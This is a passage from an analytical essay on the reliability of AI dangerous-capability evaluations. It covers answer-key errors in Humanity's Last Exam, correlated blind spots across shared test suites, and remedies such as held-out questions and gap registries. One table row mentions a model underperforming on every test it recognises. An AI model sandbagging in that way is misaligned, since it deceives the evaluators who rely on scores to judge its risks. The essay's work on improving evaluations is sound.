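The organisers dispute how common the errors are. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) estimate, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. The organisers argue that a lone reviewer can miss an old paper or a basic concept that settles the matter. This explains part of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's, but a benchmark on which experts dispute nearly one answer in six is still a poor way to distinguish models that score near the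 top.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed all 2,500 questions, using outside experts, several AI models and the team's own staff. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Because it set aside questions whenever it was unsure, these numbers do not mean that almost three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The reviewers' employer, Alibaba, also has a commercial interest because it develops the Qwen models. The repairs raised the scores of all eight leading models tested, by an average of 7 to 10 points on the revised set and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

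The errors therefore made models look less capable than they were. In a test of dangerous knowledge, such errors would be falsely reassuring. If 15% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 85% and miss a safety threshold of 90%. Four organisations could run the test, all get 85%, and take their agreement as confirmation. No developer is known to base its safety decisions on Humanity's Last Exam in this way, and the organisers excluded questions about weapons of mass destruction. But SecureBio found that models consistently disagree with a few answers in the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests that dangerous-capability suites can have the same fault.

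### More scrutiny for popular tests

Humanity's Last Exam also supports the case for sharing tests. Outsiders found its errors because the questions were public and many people cared about the scores. After releasing the questions, the organisers offered rewards for reporting mistakes, and within 13 months outside researchers had rechecked the whole set. A private test with the same faults might have stayed in use for years. Cybench also improved when the American institute repaired some of its tasks.

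The common-cause formula can show how much this scrutiny helps. Suppose that years of public correction have produced a shared suite that misses only 10% of dangers, and that everyone who runs it misses the same ones. The chance that four evaluators all miss a danger is 0.10. If each instead builds a rougher test that misses 30%, and half of those misses have a common cause, the chance is 0.15, so the shared suite is better. The separate tests do better only if less than about a third of their misses have a common cause.

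That proportion could easily be higher, because evaluators who write their own tasks still have much in common. Rausand and Lundteigen use the term "coupling factors" for properties that expose several components to the same cause of failure, such as having the same design, software, procedures or staff. AI evaluations have close equivalents, and writing new tasks removes only the first one in the table.

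| What evaluators share | Example | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Several developers run the Virology Capabilities Test | Write different tasks |
| Software | A stray dollar sign affected scores on biology tests in Inspect | Run some tests in a different harness |
| Supplier | Irregular has supplied hacking tests to four large developers | Commission another supplier |
| Type of task | Public and private hacking tests both rely on capture-the-flag exercises | Use a different format, such as a defended network |
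| List of threats | Company policies focus on biology, hacking and AI research | Have outsiders propose other threats |
| The model being tested | A model could underperform on every test it recognises | Look for underperformance directly |

Shared threat lists are probably the hardest to remove. Yu and colleagues found that most of the safety benchmarks they reviewed test only known risks. If four teams read the same threat reports and consult the same small group of virologists, they may write four different tests of the same few abilities.

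People who scrutinize a suite are also better at finding wrong answers than missing subjects, so a popular suite should become more accurate over time but not much broader. This supports sharing tests of abilities that everyone agrees on, but only weakly supports relying on those tests alone.

### Comparing the remedies

Evaluators can reduce shared errors in several ways, and the cheap ones mostly address different problems from the expensive ones.

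| Remedy | Cost | Problem it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common core, plus tests that each evaluator builds alone | High | Shared blind spots | Fairly good |
| Held-out questions shared under restrictions | Moderate | Memorised answers | Fairly good for this problem only |
| A planned retirement date | Moderate | Leaked and saturated suites | Indirect |
| Stated blind spots | Very low | Misreading of good scores | Weak |
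| Registries that show gaps | Low | Neglected dangers | None yet |

The British and American institutes already combine common and separate tests. For example, they tested Kimi K3 on both ExploitBench and a simulated company network. Three leading models had opposite results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which suggests that a second test can add information even about a risk the first one covers. But nobody has counted how often an additional test reveals a danger the common suite missed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

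Held-out questions are good at exposing memorisation and keep a test usable for longer, but they don't make it any more independent. Humanity's Last Exam keeps a private set, and used later submissions to create a second one. If a model scores much higher on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, it has probably seen the public answers. But the private questions came from similar contributors and a similar review process, so they are likely to contain similar mistakes and cover the same subjects.

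Restricted sharing also requires somebody to hold the questions, run them securely and decide who may see them. Small institutes could lose access to tests they can now download. A reasonable compromise is to publish most of a suite and keep a random sample of its questions private. Outsiders can then check the quality of the public questions and infer the quality of the private ones.

A retirement date could help evaluators who are stuck with an outdated suite because none of them wants to leave first. If the suite's writers announce at its release that they will replace it in 18 months, evaluators can plan to switch at the same time. Humanity's Last Exam has announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, to which researchers can switch when models approach the highest score that errors in the exam allow.

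Irregular builds expiry into its FrontierCyber test. Each dated snapshot fixes the tasks, software versions and scoring rules, and Irregular labels tasks that use known flaws separately from those that require finding new ones. Evaluators could retire a suite when its scores stop being informative rather than on a fixed date. SecureBio intends its public dashboard, which tracks models from nine companies on more than a dozen biology measures, to help detect that point. A fixed date is easier to plan around, but hacking abilities are improving so quickly that 18 months may be too long.

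Stating a test's blind spots takes very little effort, since its writers usually know what they left out. Yu and colleagues give the example of a benchmark of tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. If its documentation says it omits manipulation over several turns, a company is less likely to assume that a good score covers that too. But the continued use of Humanity's Last Exam after July 2025 suggests that a published warning has little effect on which tests developers run. A warning in a paper is also easy to miss, so developers should repeat it next to the score in the system card.

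A registry could make gaps visible to people who never read the papers. Inspect Evals groups its tests under headings such as coding and science, which show what it covers. A grid with threats down one side and types of test along the other would also show which combinations have no test. A maintainer could probably draw one up in a few days and update it as new tests arrive. Yu and colleagues propose that benchmark maintainers accept attacks that outside red teams discover, check them, and credit the contributors, which would give people a reason to fill the gaps. The main danger is that a threat the grid's writers left out would not appear as a gap.

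The two remedies that require the fewest resources are worth adopting even on weak evidence. But adopting them does not uncover dangers directly, so their value depends on whether someone then builds the missing tests.

### When one more independent test is worth the cost

The common-cause formula gives a rough estimate of when an evaluator should build a new test instead of running the common suite again. In the earlier example, each run of the suite misses 20% of dangers, and half of those misses have a common cause. The evaluator could instead build a rough new test that catches only 40% of dangers but has no misses in common with the suite. The table shows how much another run of the suite or the new test would lower the chance that everyone misses a danger.

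| Runs of the shared suite so far | Chance that all miss | Reduction from another run | Reduction from the new test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.009 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.0009 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.1001 | 0.00009 | 0.040 |

A second run of the shared suite is slightly more useful than the new test, because it can catch mistakes that the first evaluator made alone. The new test is more useful than a third or later run, even though it is individually much worse than the suite. If building and running the new test costs ten times as much as another run of the suite, a third run still gives about twice as much reduction per dollar. The new test is a better buy than a fourth run, because it achieves about 45 times as much for ten times the money.

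Assuming complete independence is optimistic, so suppose the new test catches only one in ten of the dangers that the shared suite has missed. Adding it after three runs of the suite lowers the chance of a universal miss by about 0.010, which is 11 times the reduction from a fourth run. If it costs ten times as much as a fourth run, the two options give roughly the same reduction for the money. If the new test catches none of those dangers because its writers worked from the same list of threats, it adds nothing in this calculation, however well made it is.

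An evaluator choosing which test to build should therefore ask which dangers the shared suite is likely to miss, and prefer a rough test for those to a polished test for dangers it already covers. Dividing the work among evaluators also helps. If four evaluators each run the shared suite and add a different test that independently catches 40% of dangers, the chance that they all miss a given danger falls from 0.10 to about 0.013. If each new test catches only 10%, the chance falls to about 0.066.

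AI may soon make the new tests much cheaper to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting again with writing many versions of a program, because language models have made each version cheaper to produce. Evaluators could do the same with tests. But if all four use the same language model to think of dangers and write the tasks, the tasks will all come from one source, and the tests may be little more independent than before.
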